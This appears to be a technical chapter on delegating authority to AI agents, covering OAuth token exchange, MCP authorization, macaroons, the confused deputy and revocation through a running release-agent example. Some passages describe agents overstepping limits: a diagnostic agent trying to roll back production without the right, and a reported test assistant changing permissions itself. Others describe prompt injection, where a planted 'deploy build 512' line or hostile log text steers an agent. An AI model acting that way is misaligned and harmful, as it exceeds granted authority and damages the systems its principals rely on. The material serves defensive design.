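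For a deployment, the audience matters less than who asked. The logic has two ways to combine people. *D ∨ B* stands for the group whose members are Dana and Ben. The group has only the rights that both members have, so an agent acting for it can do only what each of them could do alone. *D ∧ B* stands for a request that both make, which may succeed where neither could alone. Ben's presence in the channel does not make Dana's request a joint one, because he has said nothing.

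The agent may have to work when no user is logged in. If a fault report opens while Dana is asleep, her grant still lets the agent read the logs, but the work would stop if the system relied on her login session to renew a 30-minute delegation. Lampson and colleagues met the same problem with jobs that outlast a login. They suggested an always-available program that renews delegations until the user tells it to stop, but had not worked out the details. Automatic renewal restores much of the standing authority that short lifetimes were supposed to remove, so the renewing program should at least check Dana's current permissions, in case she has changed teams since making the grant.

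Some jobs have no user, such as a nightly check that the company scheduled. An empty *U* would block them, and a *U* containing every permission would make premise 2 pointless. It is better to define *U* as the permissions of whoever gave the authority, who may be a team with its own limited permissions and a manager who answers for it. The intersection is then a sound default. Exceptions such as the fraud rules belong in the access list as entries for a particular agent and principal, where a reviewer can find them.

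### Passing on less than one has

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes along a chain. If *P₀* is what Dana can give, *P₁* what the release agent receives and *P₂* what the diagnostic agent receives, then *P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂*. *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that recording the chain does not enforce the rule. A log can correctly list all three parties while each has the same rights. Some component has to compare every new grant with the one above it and reject the new grant if it is wider.

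The comparison is not always mechanical. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that attenuation needs an ordering of permissions, and that this ordering depends on the field of use. 10 March clearly falls within 1–31 March, but "read error summaries" may not be narrower than "read the payments logs", because a summary might also draw on other systems.

Attenuation also permits an agent to pass on everything it has, since every set is a subset of itself. Because attenuation restricts each delegation chain separately, the diagnostic agent could receive log access from the release agent and mailbox access from a support agent, each properly narrowed, and end up with more access than either of them had. The OpenID Foundation group calls this privilege accumulation.

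A depth limit caps how many times a permission can be passed on. In Dana's grant, the release agent may pass on log access once. A depth limit alone does little to restrict the number of recipients. If every agent may delegate to five others, a limit of three steps allows 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 recipients. Naming the recipients, as Dana does, is much stricter.

The right to delegate should be a separate permission, as in NGAC. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a case where the owner of a file may grant the rights to read, write and execute it, but not ownership, so whoever receives the right to read cannot pass it on. For agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions" over what each party may grant, because an agent can be good at a task and bad at judging whether another agent deserves trust. Such an agent may have to ask an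 outside verifier to approve the hand-over. Conversely, a security officer may need to grant access to logs that she has no business reading, so attenuation has to compare the new grant with the rights she may grant rather than those she may use.

An agent that may not delegate its access to a log can still read the log for someone else and send the text, and the log server will record only the agent that made the request. A ban on delegation may therefore lead to the same disclosure with a worse record. This is a reason to allow narrow delegation where the work requires it, but a weak reason to let the release agent delegate its right to deploy, since it can deploy the software itself when a colleague shows that a deployment is necessary.

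### The hand-over to the diagnostic agent

On Wednesday 10 March at 14:00, payments slow down shortly after a release. The release agent proposes a grant to the diagnostic agent:

| Field | Dana to the release agent | Release agent to the diagnostic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read |
| Resource | All payments logs | Payments logs from 12:00 to 15:00 that day |
| Condition | None | The fault report is open |
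| Period | 1–31 March | 10 March, 14:05–18:00 |
| Right to delegate | Yes, to the diagnostic agent | No |

The service that records grants confirms that the release agent still has access, that Dana allowed this recipient, and that no field in the new grant is broader than in hers. It stores the new grant with a link to Dana's, so that revoking hers later can also revoke this one.

At 14:10 the diagnostic agent requests the logs under its own certificate, as *G for (R for D)*. If the company has barred it from customer records, the log server withholds those entries, even though Dana and the release agent may read them. At 14:30 the agent concludes that the new version is at fault and tries to restore the old one. The deployment service refuses, because nobody gave the diagnostic agent the right to deploy. The agent also tries and fails to share the logs with a third agent, so it reports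 its finding to the release agent.

Suppose the report reads "restore the previous version now". The release agent has permission to do that. If it simply obeys, the diagnostic agent has caused a deployment it had no right to make, even though every check worked.

### The confused deputy

This failure got its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs, was in a directory called SYSX. The operators gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX so that it could record statistics in one of them, STAT. Users could also tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. One user chose BILL, the file in SYSX that contained the billing information. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the debugging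 output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs were inadequate. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could reject BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its own authority and the user's for each file, but soon some programs needed more than two authorities, some of them unrelated to files. Hardy traces the problem to a program that acted for two parties and could not keep their authority separate.

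Almost the same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the release agent keeps a record of releases that only it may write to. A contractor asks it to save a test report and gives the name of that record as the destination. The agent uses its own permission to save the report there and overwrites the record.

Recent definitions of a confused deputy focus on the mismatch between the user's permissions and the deputy's. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a confused deputy exists when a user's request causes a deputy to use a privilege that the user lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a similar test and gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. These definitions cover the overwritten bills, but they also cover the compiler's normal work, because the user had no right to write to STAT either, and the compiler wrote to it because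 he ran the program. BILL was different because the user chose the file and the compiler supplied the authority.

The intersection rule fails in the same way. It would have saved the bills, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics. Nor does it always prevent a deputy from being misused, although *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* holds that limiting a deputy to the intersection of the chain rules out the problem by design. Suppose an attacker plants the sentence "deploy build 512" in a log that the release agent reads for Dana. Both Dana and the agent may deploy, so only the limits of the task and the conditions on production can prevent the deployment. The attacker has no permissions, but the rule doesn't include him in the intersection. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes how text that an agent has to read can induce it to use its authority for someone else's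 purpose in this way.

An agent may try to exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala recalls a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala would delegate one named action on one named resource, such as submitting a single request for viewing access, and leave the power to grant access with a separate service. This is one developer's account of one test, but his remedy doesn't depend on how often agents behave this way.

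### Carrying the permission with the request

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The operators would give the compiler a capability for STAT when they installed it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass a capability for the output file along with the request. The user in the story had no capability for BILL, so he could not have passed one. The compiler would no longer need to examine file names or decide whose authority applied.

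In the agent's case, the contractor would have to supply a capability for the file where his report will go. But a language model works with text, which is easy to forge, so the program around the model has to hold the capabilities and show the model only labels, such as "destination 1". The model may still pick the wrong label if the release record is also on the list. It is safer to leave the record out of the contractor's task and have fixed code update it.

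Capabilities have weaknesses too. *Proof-of-Continuity* notes that when possession is enough to use a permission, the holder can use it even for a purpose unrelated to the request that brought it. Abadi and colleagues considered the spread of transferable capabilities a serious concern because the service never checks whether the holder is a reasonable delegate. Signed tokens need extra protection for the same reason. Hardy reported that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than those built on access lists, and that adding capabilities to an older design could combine the drawbacks of both. He worked for the company behind one such system, KeyKOS, so his comparison deserves some caution, though his diagnosis of the compiler does not depend on it.

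### Who could gain access later?

Before Dana lets an agent pass on a permission, she may want proof that it will never reach the wrong party. Harrison and colleagues showed that no general method can provide such proof. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. Commands check for certain rights, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. As with NGAC graphs, the table is safe if no sequence of commands can create new access, but here safety is tested for one right at a time. Dana would leave herself and other trusted people out of the test, since they could hand out the right themselves.

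The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape. Rights represent the symbols on the tape and the state of the machine, and ownership links each cell to the next. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No program can predict that for every machine, so the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in all cases. For some fixed sets of commands, no program can answer it even when only the starting table varies.

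Restrictions make the question decidable, at a price:

| Restriction | Difficulty | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Nothing |
| Each command makes only one change | Decidable, but NP-complete, so probably slow in the worst case | A command cannot create a file and record its owner |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Decidable, but complete for polynomial space, so probably slower still | No new agents or files |
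| The particular system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Decidable in time proportional to the system's size | The organisation must use that system's rules |

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original argument about commands that make one change, and offered a correction. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* dates the system in the last row to the same year as the general result. Harrison and colleagues did not see their result as cause for despair, because it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe.

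Dana's grant is easy to check by hand, because it allows only one hand-over, to one named agent. The difficulty returns if agents can start new agents and give them the right to delegate, because the table can then grow without limit. A company can avoid this by fixing the list of agents that may receive or pass on sensitive permissions. A program can then check for leaks by applying every command that adds rights, ignoring all deletions, and repeating until no new rights appear. If the commands test only for rights that are present, as in the 1976 model, this procedure finds every possible leak. It may also report leaks that could never happen because deletions would prevent them.

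## How tokens carry delegated authority

When the diagnostic agent requests the payments logs on 10 March, the log server needs evidence that Dana's authority was delegated to the caller. On the web, this evidence is usually a token from OAuth 2.0, a framework the IETF published in 2012. OAuth was originally designed to let people give one application access to their data in another without sharing a password. It therefore already covers a person, a program acting for them, and a service that must decide whether to trust the program. Later extensions add much of what an agent needs.

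### A token in place of a password

OAuth has four parties. The resource owner is the person who can grant access, here Dana. The client is the program that requests access, here the program around the release agent's model. A resource server holds the resource, and the deployment service and the log server are both resource servers. The authorization server issues access tokens, which the client presents to resource servers. A scope is a short string, such as `deploy`, that limits what a token permits.

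The usual sequence is:

1. The client sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. Dana logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and proves that it is the same client that started the process.
5. The client attaches the token to each request, and the resource server checks it.

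The agent never receives Dana's password, and its token can expire within minutes. An agent that works with no user present can skip the first three steps and get a token under its own name, but that token has no connection to Dana.

OAuth splits the access decision between two servers. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token, and the resource server decides whether the token covers each request. If the token contains too little detail, the resource server has little to base its decision on.

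### What a scope leaves out

The scope `deploy` doesn't specify the service, the environment, the hours or the ticket, so a token with that scope works on a Saturday as well as on a Tuesday. The company could define longer scopes such as `deploy:payments:production`, but these would multiply just as roles do, and none would contain a ticket number.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, accept scopes for fixed requests, such as reading a user's profile, but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. Their extension, RFC 9396, lets the client send a list of structured objects called `authorization_details`. (An RFC is a numbered document in the series that contains the IETF's standards.) Dana's three permissions could look like this:

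```
[
  { "type": "release",
    "actions": ["deploy"],
    "locations": ["deploy.corp.example"],
    "identifier": "payments-staging",
    "period": ["2027-03-01T00:00Z", "2027-04-01T00:00Z"] },

  { "type": "release",
    "actions": ["deploy"],
    "locations": ["deploy.corp.example"],
    "identifier": "payments-production",
    "period": ["2027-03-01T00:00Z", "2027-04-01T00:00Z"],
    "window": { "days": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5],
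                "from": "09:00", "until": "16:00", "zone": "UTC" },
    "require": ["tests_passed", "ticket_approved"] },

  { "type": "logs",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["logs.corp.example"],
    "identifier": "payments",
    "period": ["2027-03-01T00:00Z", "2027-04-01T00:00Z"],
    "delegate_to": ["diagnostic-agent"] }
]
```

The standard requires `type` and also defines `actions`, `locations` and `identifier`. The company had to define the other fields itself. The permissions need separate objects because an object with two actions and two locations requests both actions at both locations. Merging the second and third objects would therefore also request the right to deploy at the log server.

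The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field. If an engineer misspells `window` as `windw`, the request fails, whereas a more lenient server might ignore the field and issue a token without the office-hours limit. But the client has to know the right names in advance. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that the standard gives the client no way to look them up, and proposes one. Until something like it is in use, the people who build the agent and the people who run the deployment service have to agree on the fields directly.

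The authorization server also can't check on 1 March whether the tests will pass on 9 March. It can copy the conditions into the token and leave the deployment service to check them, or it can check them itself when the agent is ready to deploy and issue a token for that one release. The second method is closer to the standard's example, a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. The deployment service still has to claim the ticket before it starts work, since Ben may withdraw his approval after the server issues the token.

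A request can contain both scopes and `authorization_details`, but Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of the two. Otherwise, if the release agent's token contains the scope `deploy` as well as the detailed limits, an older deployment service may read only the scope and allow everything.

### Dana and the agent in one token

An ordinary access token may identify the user and the client software, but it has no standard place for a separate party to whom the user has delegated authority. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), define a way to trade one token for another, RFC 8693, which fills this gap. On Tuesday 9 March at 11:00, the release agent's program sends the authorization server two tokens. The `subject_token` represents Dana and the `actor_token` represents the agent. The server validates both, applies its policy and returns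 a new token. Decoded, it might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "auth.corp.example",
  "aud": "deploy.corp.example",
  "sub": "dana@corp.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/release/payments/17" },
  "iat": 1804590000,
  "exp": 1804590300,
  "jti": "tok-7731",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "release",
      "actions": ["deploy"],
      "identifier": "payments-production",
      "ticket": "CHG-118",
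      "version": "sha256:9f2c..." }
  ]
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named values called claims. The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, and the token is valid for five minutes, from `iat` to `exp`. The `jti` claim is the token's serial number. OAuth's terms can mislead because the `sub` (subject) claim identifies Dana, the principal, while the agent making the request is in the `act` (actor) claim.

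If the program sends only Dana's token, the server can't express delegation, because the new token would have Dana in `sub` and no actor. The deployment service would then treat the agent as Dana. Even if the program sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues leave it to the server's policy whether the new token includes the agent. A company that wants delegation therefore has to configure its server to refuse exchanges without an actor, and its deployment service to refuse agents' tokens that have no `act` claim.

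The server must also decide whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can contain a `may_act` claim with the agent's identifier, which the server compares with the `actor_token`. The claim is optional, but without it or an equivalent check, a client that holds Dana's token could pair it with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a new token that records a delegation Dana never made. The server should also authenticate the client that requests the exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for other tokens.

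### Longer chains, and who counts

When the release agent hands log access to the diagnostic agent, another exchange adds a level:

```
"sub": "dana@corp.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/diagnostic/3",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://corp.example/release/payments/17" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current caller, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. A service may base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor; earlier actors are informational. The log server can therefore admit the diagnostic agent on behalf of Dana, but it cannot require that the request came through the release agent. The logic of Lampson and colleagues allowed such a rule, because an access list could contain the whole chain. With OAuth, the authorization server has to check the chain before it issues the token.

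The restriction is prudent because only the authorization server vouches for the earlier entries. The release agent has not signed its own entry, so the log server has no independent proof that it took part. The entries also contain only identities. An expiry time or audience inside `act` has no meaning, so the log server can't tell from the chain whether the diagnostic agent received less authority than the release agent had. Any reduction in authority happened because the authorization server compared the old permissions with the new ones.

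That comparison is hard to automate. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, no standard method can compare two arbitrary `authorization_details`, because each service defines its own fields. For example, `write` may include `read` at one service but not at another. For the logs, the company has to write code that treats 12:00 to 15:00 on 10 March as within March, and a request without `delegate_to` as narrower than one with it.

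The history isn't uniform either. If an agent exchanges the same token twice, its name may appear twice, and an auditor counting levels would count a hand-over that never happened. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard lacks common rules for extending, disclosing and validating a chain, and propose six profiles, some of which reveal only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent an actor, or classify it as an agent or a person, for instance, across different kinds of token. Both are drafts, so for now a company that uses nested actors is relying on its own conventions.

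### Tokens in the wrong hands

Suppose the release agent sends a token to a log-search tool from an outside supplier. If the deployment service accepted the same token, the supplier could deploy software as Dana's agent. Audience restriction prevents this. The client specifies the server it will use the token with, the authorization server puts that server's identifier in the `aud` claim, and every other server rejects the token.

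An audience doesn't help if a thief takes a token for the deployment service and presents it there. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF standardised in 2023 as RFC 9449, ties a token to a key:

1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key and includes the public key.
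3. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token, in a claim called `cnf`.
4. For each later request, the client signs a new proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
5. The resource server checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the fingerprint and rejects proofs that are too old. It can also reject a number it has already seen.

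A thief who finds the token in a file can't make the DPoP proof in step 4. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If an agent sends all its tool calls to one address and puts the tool's name and arguments in the body, the signed fields don't show whether a call reads a log or deploys to production. DPoP also doesn't stop a harmful call that hostile text has led the agent to make, because the proof for that call is genuine.

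### Tools the agent has not met before

OAuth's designers could assume that a developer had registered each client with each service beforehand, but an agent may discover a new tool server in the middle of a task. Under the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server that receives a request without a token replies with the address of a document that describes the server and lists the authorization server to use. The client can identify itself with a web address where it publishes its own description, so nobody has to register it by hand.

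Implementations that follow the specification must restrict each token to its intended audience. The client must specify the MCP server in its token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support that parameter, and the MCP server must refuse any token that was not meant for it. The MCP server also may not pass the agent's token on to the systems behind it, so an MCP server in front of the deployment service needs a second token. Token exchange could supply one that still identifies both Dana and the agent, but MCP's list of supporting standards doesn't include token exchange, DPoP or Rich Authorization Requests. A company in a hurry may instead give the MCP server an account that can deploy everything, which recreates the conditions for Hardy's confused deputy.

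MCP's handling of scopes favours convenience. If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server replies with the required scopes, and the client requests a new token with those scopes plus all the earlier ones. This avoids losing access that the client still needs. But if the release agent reads logs, then rehearses, then deploys to production, it ends up with a token for all three. The next hostile line in a log then reaches an agent that can deploy. Using a separate token for each task would avoid this. Under MCP, clients should request every scope on the server's published list when the server doesn't specify which ones an operation needs, so a carelessly written list leads to an overly broad grant.

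*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that an MCP deployment may involve several services and organisations, which creates more trust relationships than there are between a user and a single application. An agent with tools from ten suppliers may deal with ten authorization servers, and a malicious server could try to trick the client into sending it a code issued by another. The July 2026 revision has the client record which server it expects a reply from and compare that with the issuer named in the reply. Authorization servers don't yet have to include the issuer, though a later revision will probably require it. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients also must not reuse their own credentials with a different authorization server.

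MCP's authorization rules are a published specification that suppliers can build to now, but they are optional and cover only HTTP connections. A tool server that runs on Dana's computer and communicates directly with the client is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, and those may well be Dana's own.

### Access to another company's service

Suppose the ticket system belongs to an outside company, and the release agent has to add a note to ticket CHG-118. Under ordinary OAuth, Dana would approve the agent's access at the ticket company, and her employer would never see the approval. A few hundred engineers using a few dozen tools would create thousands of such approvals, with no central list of them.

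*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) routes the request through the identity provider, the service that Dana's company uses for staff logins and that the ticket company already trusts. The agent's program sends the provider proof of Dana's login. The provider checks company policy and returns a signed grant addressed to the ticket company's authorization server. The program then exchanges the grant at that server for an access token. The ticket company still decides whether to accept the grant and what the token permits.

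Dana doesn't approve anything in this process. This spares her a series of consent screens that she would soon stop reading, and lets the company block a tool for everyone at once. But the agent can also gain access to a service in her name without her knowledge, so the company should give her a list of these connections.

The grant identifies Dana and the client software, but not yet the agent. A program may also send an `actor_token`, but the draft does not define what the provider should do with it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine a user's valid token with an unrelated agent's token to overstate the agent's authority, and that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. A client can use DPoP to tie the grant to a key, but the provider may silently ignore the proof, so the client should check that the grant contains the key's fingerprint.

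This draft is a working document of the IETF's OAuth group and not yet a standard. Its fourth revision, from May 2026, expires on 22 November unless the group renews it. Parecki (2026) told the group in a message that the revision took account of feedback from several teams building parts of the design. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a post on the developer's blog rohitraj.tech, reports that MCP adopted the grant in June for an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. If that is right, companies will depend on the draft before its text is final.

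### Inside the company

One deployment may pass through a gateway, the deployment service, the ticket service and an installer. If each of them forwards the agent's access token, an attacker who controls any one of them can reuse the token. If they drop it, the installer can no longer identify who asked for the deployment.

*Transaction Tokens* replaces the access token at the edge of the company's systems. As Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe it, the gateway exchanges the access token for one that is valid only inside the company, for minutes at most, and every service passes it on unchanged. For the release, its main claims might be:

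```
{
  "aud": "corp.example",
  "iat": 1804590000,
  "exp": 1804590120,
  "txn": "txn-20270309-0412",
  "sub": "dana@corp.example",
  "req_wl": "gateway.corp.example",
  "scope": "release.deploy",
  "tctx": { "service": "payments",
            "environment": "production",
            "ticket": "CHG-118",
            "version": "sha256:9f2c..." }
}
```

The details in `tctx` stay fixed for the whole transaction. If a compromised deployment service substitutes another version, the installer can check the file against the hash in the token and refuse the file. The token service must not grant a wider scope than the original token had, and it must refuse the request if it can't determine the original scope.

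These tokens are weaker in other ways. A stolen one works until it expires, unless each service records the transaction numbers it has already received. Copies of a service can't do this reliably if they share no memory. A transaction token may also outlast the access token behind it if company policy allows this. Services must ignore claims they don't recognise. If the company adds a claim such as `"no_restart": true`, an older installer will ignore it and restart the servers. Every restriction should therefore be in a field that all the services already check.

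The example also doesn't identify the release agent, because `sub` contains Dana and `req_wl` contains the gateway. The IETF's draft extension *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (April 2026) adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that set it to work. An agent that operates independently may leave out the principal, but the company shouldn't allow that, even for a nightly job.

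The main draft is much further along than the other. Tulshibagwale and colleagues published its eleventh revision in July 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it and aims to submit it in December to the IESG, which approves IETF standards.

### Macaroons: narrowing a token offline

In all these designs, a party that wants to delegate only part of its authority must ask a server for a new token. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Macaroons: Cookies with Contextual Caveats for Decentralized Authorization in the Cloud*. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting anyone.

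The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The log server chooses a secret key *K* and creates a macaroon for the release agent:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant-42")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "resource = payments logs")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2027-04-01T00:00Z")
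```

The agent receives the four lines of text and the last code, *s3*. On 10 March it wants to give the diagnostic agent less than this, so it uses *s3* as the key for the next step:

```
s4 = HMAC(s3, "entries from 2027-03-10 12:00 to 15:00")
s5 = HMAC(s4, "time < 2027-03-10T18:00Z")
s6 = HMAC(s5, "caller = diagnostic agent")
```

It passes on the seven lines of text and *s6*. The log server starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s6*. It then checks that every caveat is true, including the last one, which requires the diagnostic agent to present its certificate.

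To delete the last line, the diagnostic agent would need *s5*, which matches the shorter text, but it can't derive *s5* from *s6*. It can add a line such as "time < 2028-01-01", but this gives it no extra authority because the earlier limits must still hold. The authority can only shrink, so no server has to check whether one permission is narrower than another. This depends on the log server refusing any caveat it doesn't recognise, which is the opposite of the rule for unknown claims in a transaction token.

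A caveat can also require proof from a third party. The deployment service could issue a macaroon that works only with a second macaroon from the ticket system confirming that Ben approved the release. The ticket system doesn't need any information about what the first macaroon permits.

| | Exchanged OAuth tokens | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | The authorization server, on request | Any holder, offline |
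| What prevents widening | The server's comparison of old and new permissions | The chained codes |
| Who can verify the token | Any service that has the issuer's public key | Only a service that has the secret key |
| Who appears in it | The user and the actors | Nobody, unless a caveat includes a name |

Macaroons guarantee attenuation more strongly but give the company less control. The authorization server can refuse or record a hand-over, whereas the log server can detect a macaroon's new holder only when that holder makes a request. Anyone holding a macaroon can use it unless it has a caveat restricting the caller, so Dana's rule that only the diagnostic agent may receive log access would have to be in the macaroon from the start, for example as "caller = release agent or diagnostic agent".

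OAuth's signed tokens are simpler to verify than macaroons when many services are involved. A service that can verify a macaroon holds the secret key, so it can also create macaroons with no restrictions. This hardly matters if the log server checks only its own macaroons, but if forty services shared one key, any of them could forge access to the other thirty-nine. But macaroons use HMAC, which takes far less computation than a public-key signature, and this is useful when an agent makes thousands of requests.

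Each recipient of a token with nested actors can see who Dana is and which agents worked for her. This may be harmless inside one company, but an outside supplier could use it to map the company's staff and systems. To protect privacy, Jones and colleagues recommend including only the minimum data and allow a pseudonym for the user. A macaroon can have an opaque identifier and no names, but each holder can read the ordinary caveats that earlier holders added. For example, the diagnostic agent can see when the fault occurred.

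Macaroons don't include names, so they also can't replace the `act` claim. The chain of codes proves that somebody added the 18:00 limit, but not that it was the release agent. A company could use both, with an OAuth token to identify the parties and a macaroon to limit what they can do, but its engineers would have to maintain two systems.

### Three linked tokens

Tobin South and colleagues made one of the more complete proposals for agents in 2025, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the login standard that adds identity tokens to OAuth. A service that an agent calls would be able to check three tokens:

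1. The user's identity token shows who Dana is.
2. An agent identity token describes the agent, and can include facts about its capabilities and limits.
3. A delegation token refers to both of the others, and states what Dana allows this agent to do and until when.

The deployment service would verify the signatures, confirm that the delegation token refers to these two identities and check the request against the token's limits. Compared with an `act` claim, this design gives the agent its own description, so a service could refuse an agent whose identity token lacks a security certification, even if Dana has delegated authority to it. The design also makes the delegation a separate object that an auditor can keep and inspect.

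A signed description of an agent is only as reliable as its signer. If the agent's supplier signs it, any limits it states rest on the supplier's word. The same is true of a delegation token. If the identity provider signs the token on a user's behalf, it proves only what the provider recorded, and a fault or break-in at the provider could produce delegations the user never made.

South and colleagues also want users to be able to state limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into structured rules that people can audit. Dana could write "only during office hours" and get back a rule with days, times and a time zone. This would help people who can't write `authorization_details` by hand. But the translation could easily set the wrong hours, such as 09:00 to 17:00, or leave out the time zone. The services will enforce the structured rule rather than her sentence, so Dana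 has to check the rule before it takes effect.

### Tracing an action back

On 11 March, an investigator wants to know why the diagnostic agent read the payments logs the day before. The log entry should contain enough to reach the agent, the person and the grant:

| Entry | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time and decision | 10 March, 14:10:03; permitted | Log server |
| Action and resource | Read; payments logs, 12:00–15:00 | The request |
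| Agent and instance | `spiffe://corp.example/diagnostic/3` | `act`, checked against the caller's certificate |
| Earlier agent | `spiffe://corp.example/release/payments/17` | Nested `act` |
| Person | Dana | `sub` |
| Grant and parent grant | G-42.1; G-42 | A claim the company adds |
| Token | Its serial number or a hash | `jti`, or computed by the log server |
| Transaction | txn-20270310-0958 | `txn` |
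| Policy version | 2027-03-08 | Policy decision point |

The grant is the easiest entry to leave out, because none of the standards above requires a claim for it. Without that entry, the investigator can see that the diagnostic agent acted for Dana but not which of her decisions allowed this. The policy version matters if somebody changes the rules between the event and the investigation. Refused requests need the same entries, because a refusal such as the diagnostic agent's failed attempt to restore the old version at 14:30 may be the first sign of a fault.

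The authorization server should keep its own record of each exchange, with hashes of the tokens it received and the token it issued. The investigator can then follow the hashes from the last token back to Dana's, without relying only on the nested `act` claims. For calls inside the company, the investigator can use the transaction number to follow the chain, if every service logs it.

Nobody should log a whole token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid it for transaction tokens, because someone who reads the log could replay a token or find personal data in it. They allow logging a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. The rule is especially important here because the release agent reads logs as part of its job. If the payments service logged another engineer's access token, the release agent could find it there, and hostile text nearby could include an instruction to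 use it.

A complete entry still doesn't prove that Dana wanted the action. Suppose the agent reads the planted sentence "deploy build 512" and deploys that build to staging, where Dana set no conditions. The token identifies Dana and the agent and has a valid signature, just as it would if she had asked for the build. The signature proves that the authorization server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. Dana herself only approved the grant, on 1 March, eight days before the agent chose the build.

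The company can get better evidence by asking Dana to approve a single release and recording the text she saw on the screen. The authorization server should write that text from the fields of the request, because an agent that writes its own description can make a risky release look routine. Even then, the record shows only that someone logged in as Dana pressed a button below that text. Tulshibagwale and colleagues treat the intent or purpose of a transaction as a key part of its context, but the requesting program supplies that value when it asks for the token. In the example, the value is `release.deploy`, and it would be the same for build 512.

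## Revocation: ending authority already granted

Suppose Dana learns on 9 March that a planted sentence caused the release agent to deploy build 512. She wants to end the agent's authority well before 31 March, and her grant lets her do so. But the grant is a record in one system, and certificates, tokens and stored decisions in several other systems depend on it. Any of these may let the agent continue to act after Dana has changed the record.

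### What there is to revoke

Dana's company could end seven different things, and each leaves something else in place:

| What ends | Release example | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company retires `payments-release` in its register | Tokens that services accept without consulting the register |
| Credential | The company revokes the certificate of instance 17 | Other instances, and instance 17 too if it can get a new certificate |
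| Token | The authorization server cancels `tok-7731` | The agent can request another token |
| Role assignment | An administrator removes the agent from releaser | Permissions the agent holds directly or through another role |
| Grant | Dana ends the permission to deploy to production | Staging deployments and log access |
| Right to delegate | The agent may no longer share log access | Perhaps the hand-overs it has already made |
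| Action in progress | The deployment service halts a deployment | The agent can start another |

Cancelling a token achieves little by itself, because the agent still has its certificate and its grant and can get a new token within seconds. Revoking a certificate has the same weakness while the agent's registration entry remains in SPIRE. Retiring the identity may stop too much, since Dana might still want the agent to rehearse releases in staging. Usually she should end the grant and the tokens that depend on it. Retiring the identity and revoking the certificates matter more when she no longer trusts the agent at all.

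These choices are unavailable when an agent shares an identity with a person or with other agents. The OpenID Foundation group wants a kill switch that ends one agent's identity in real time without affecting the person's account or other agents. If the release agent logs in with Dana's password, the company can stop it only by locking Dana out. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share one service account, so revoking that account stops all of them.

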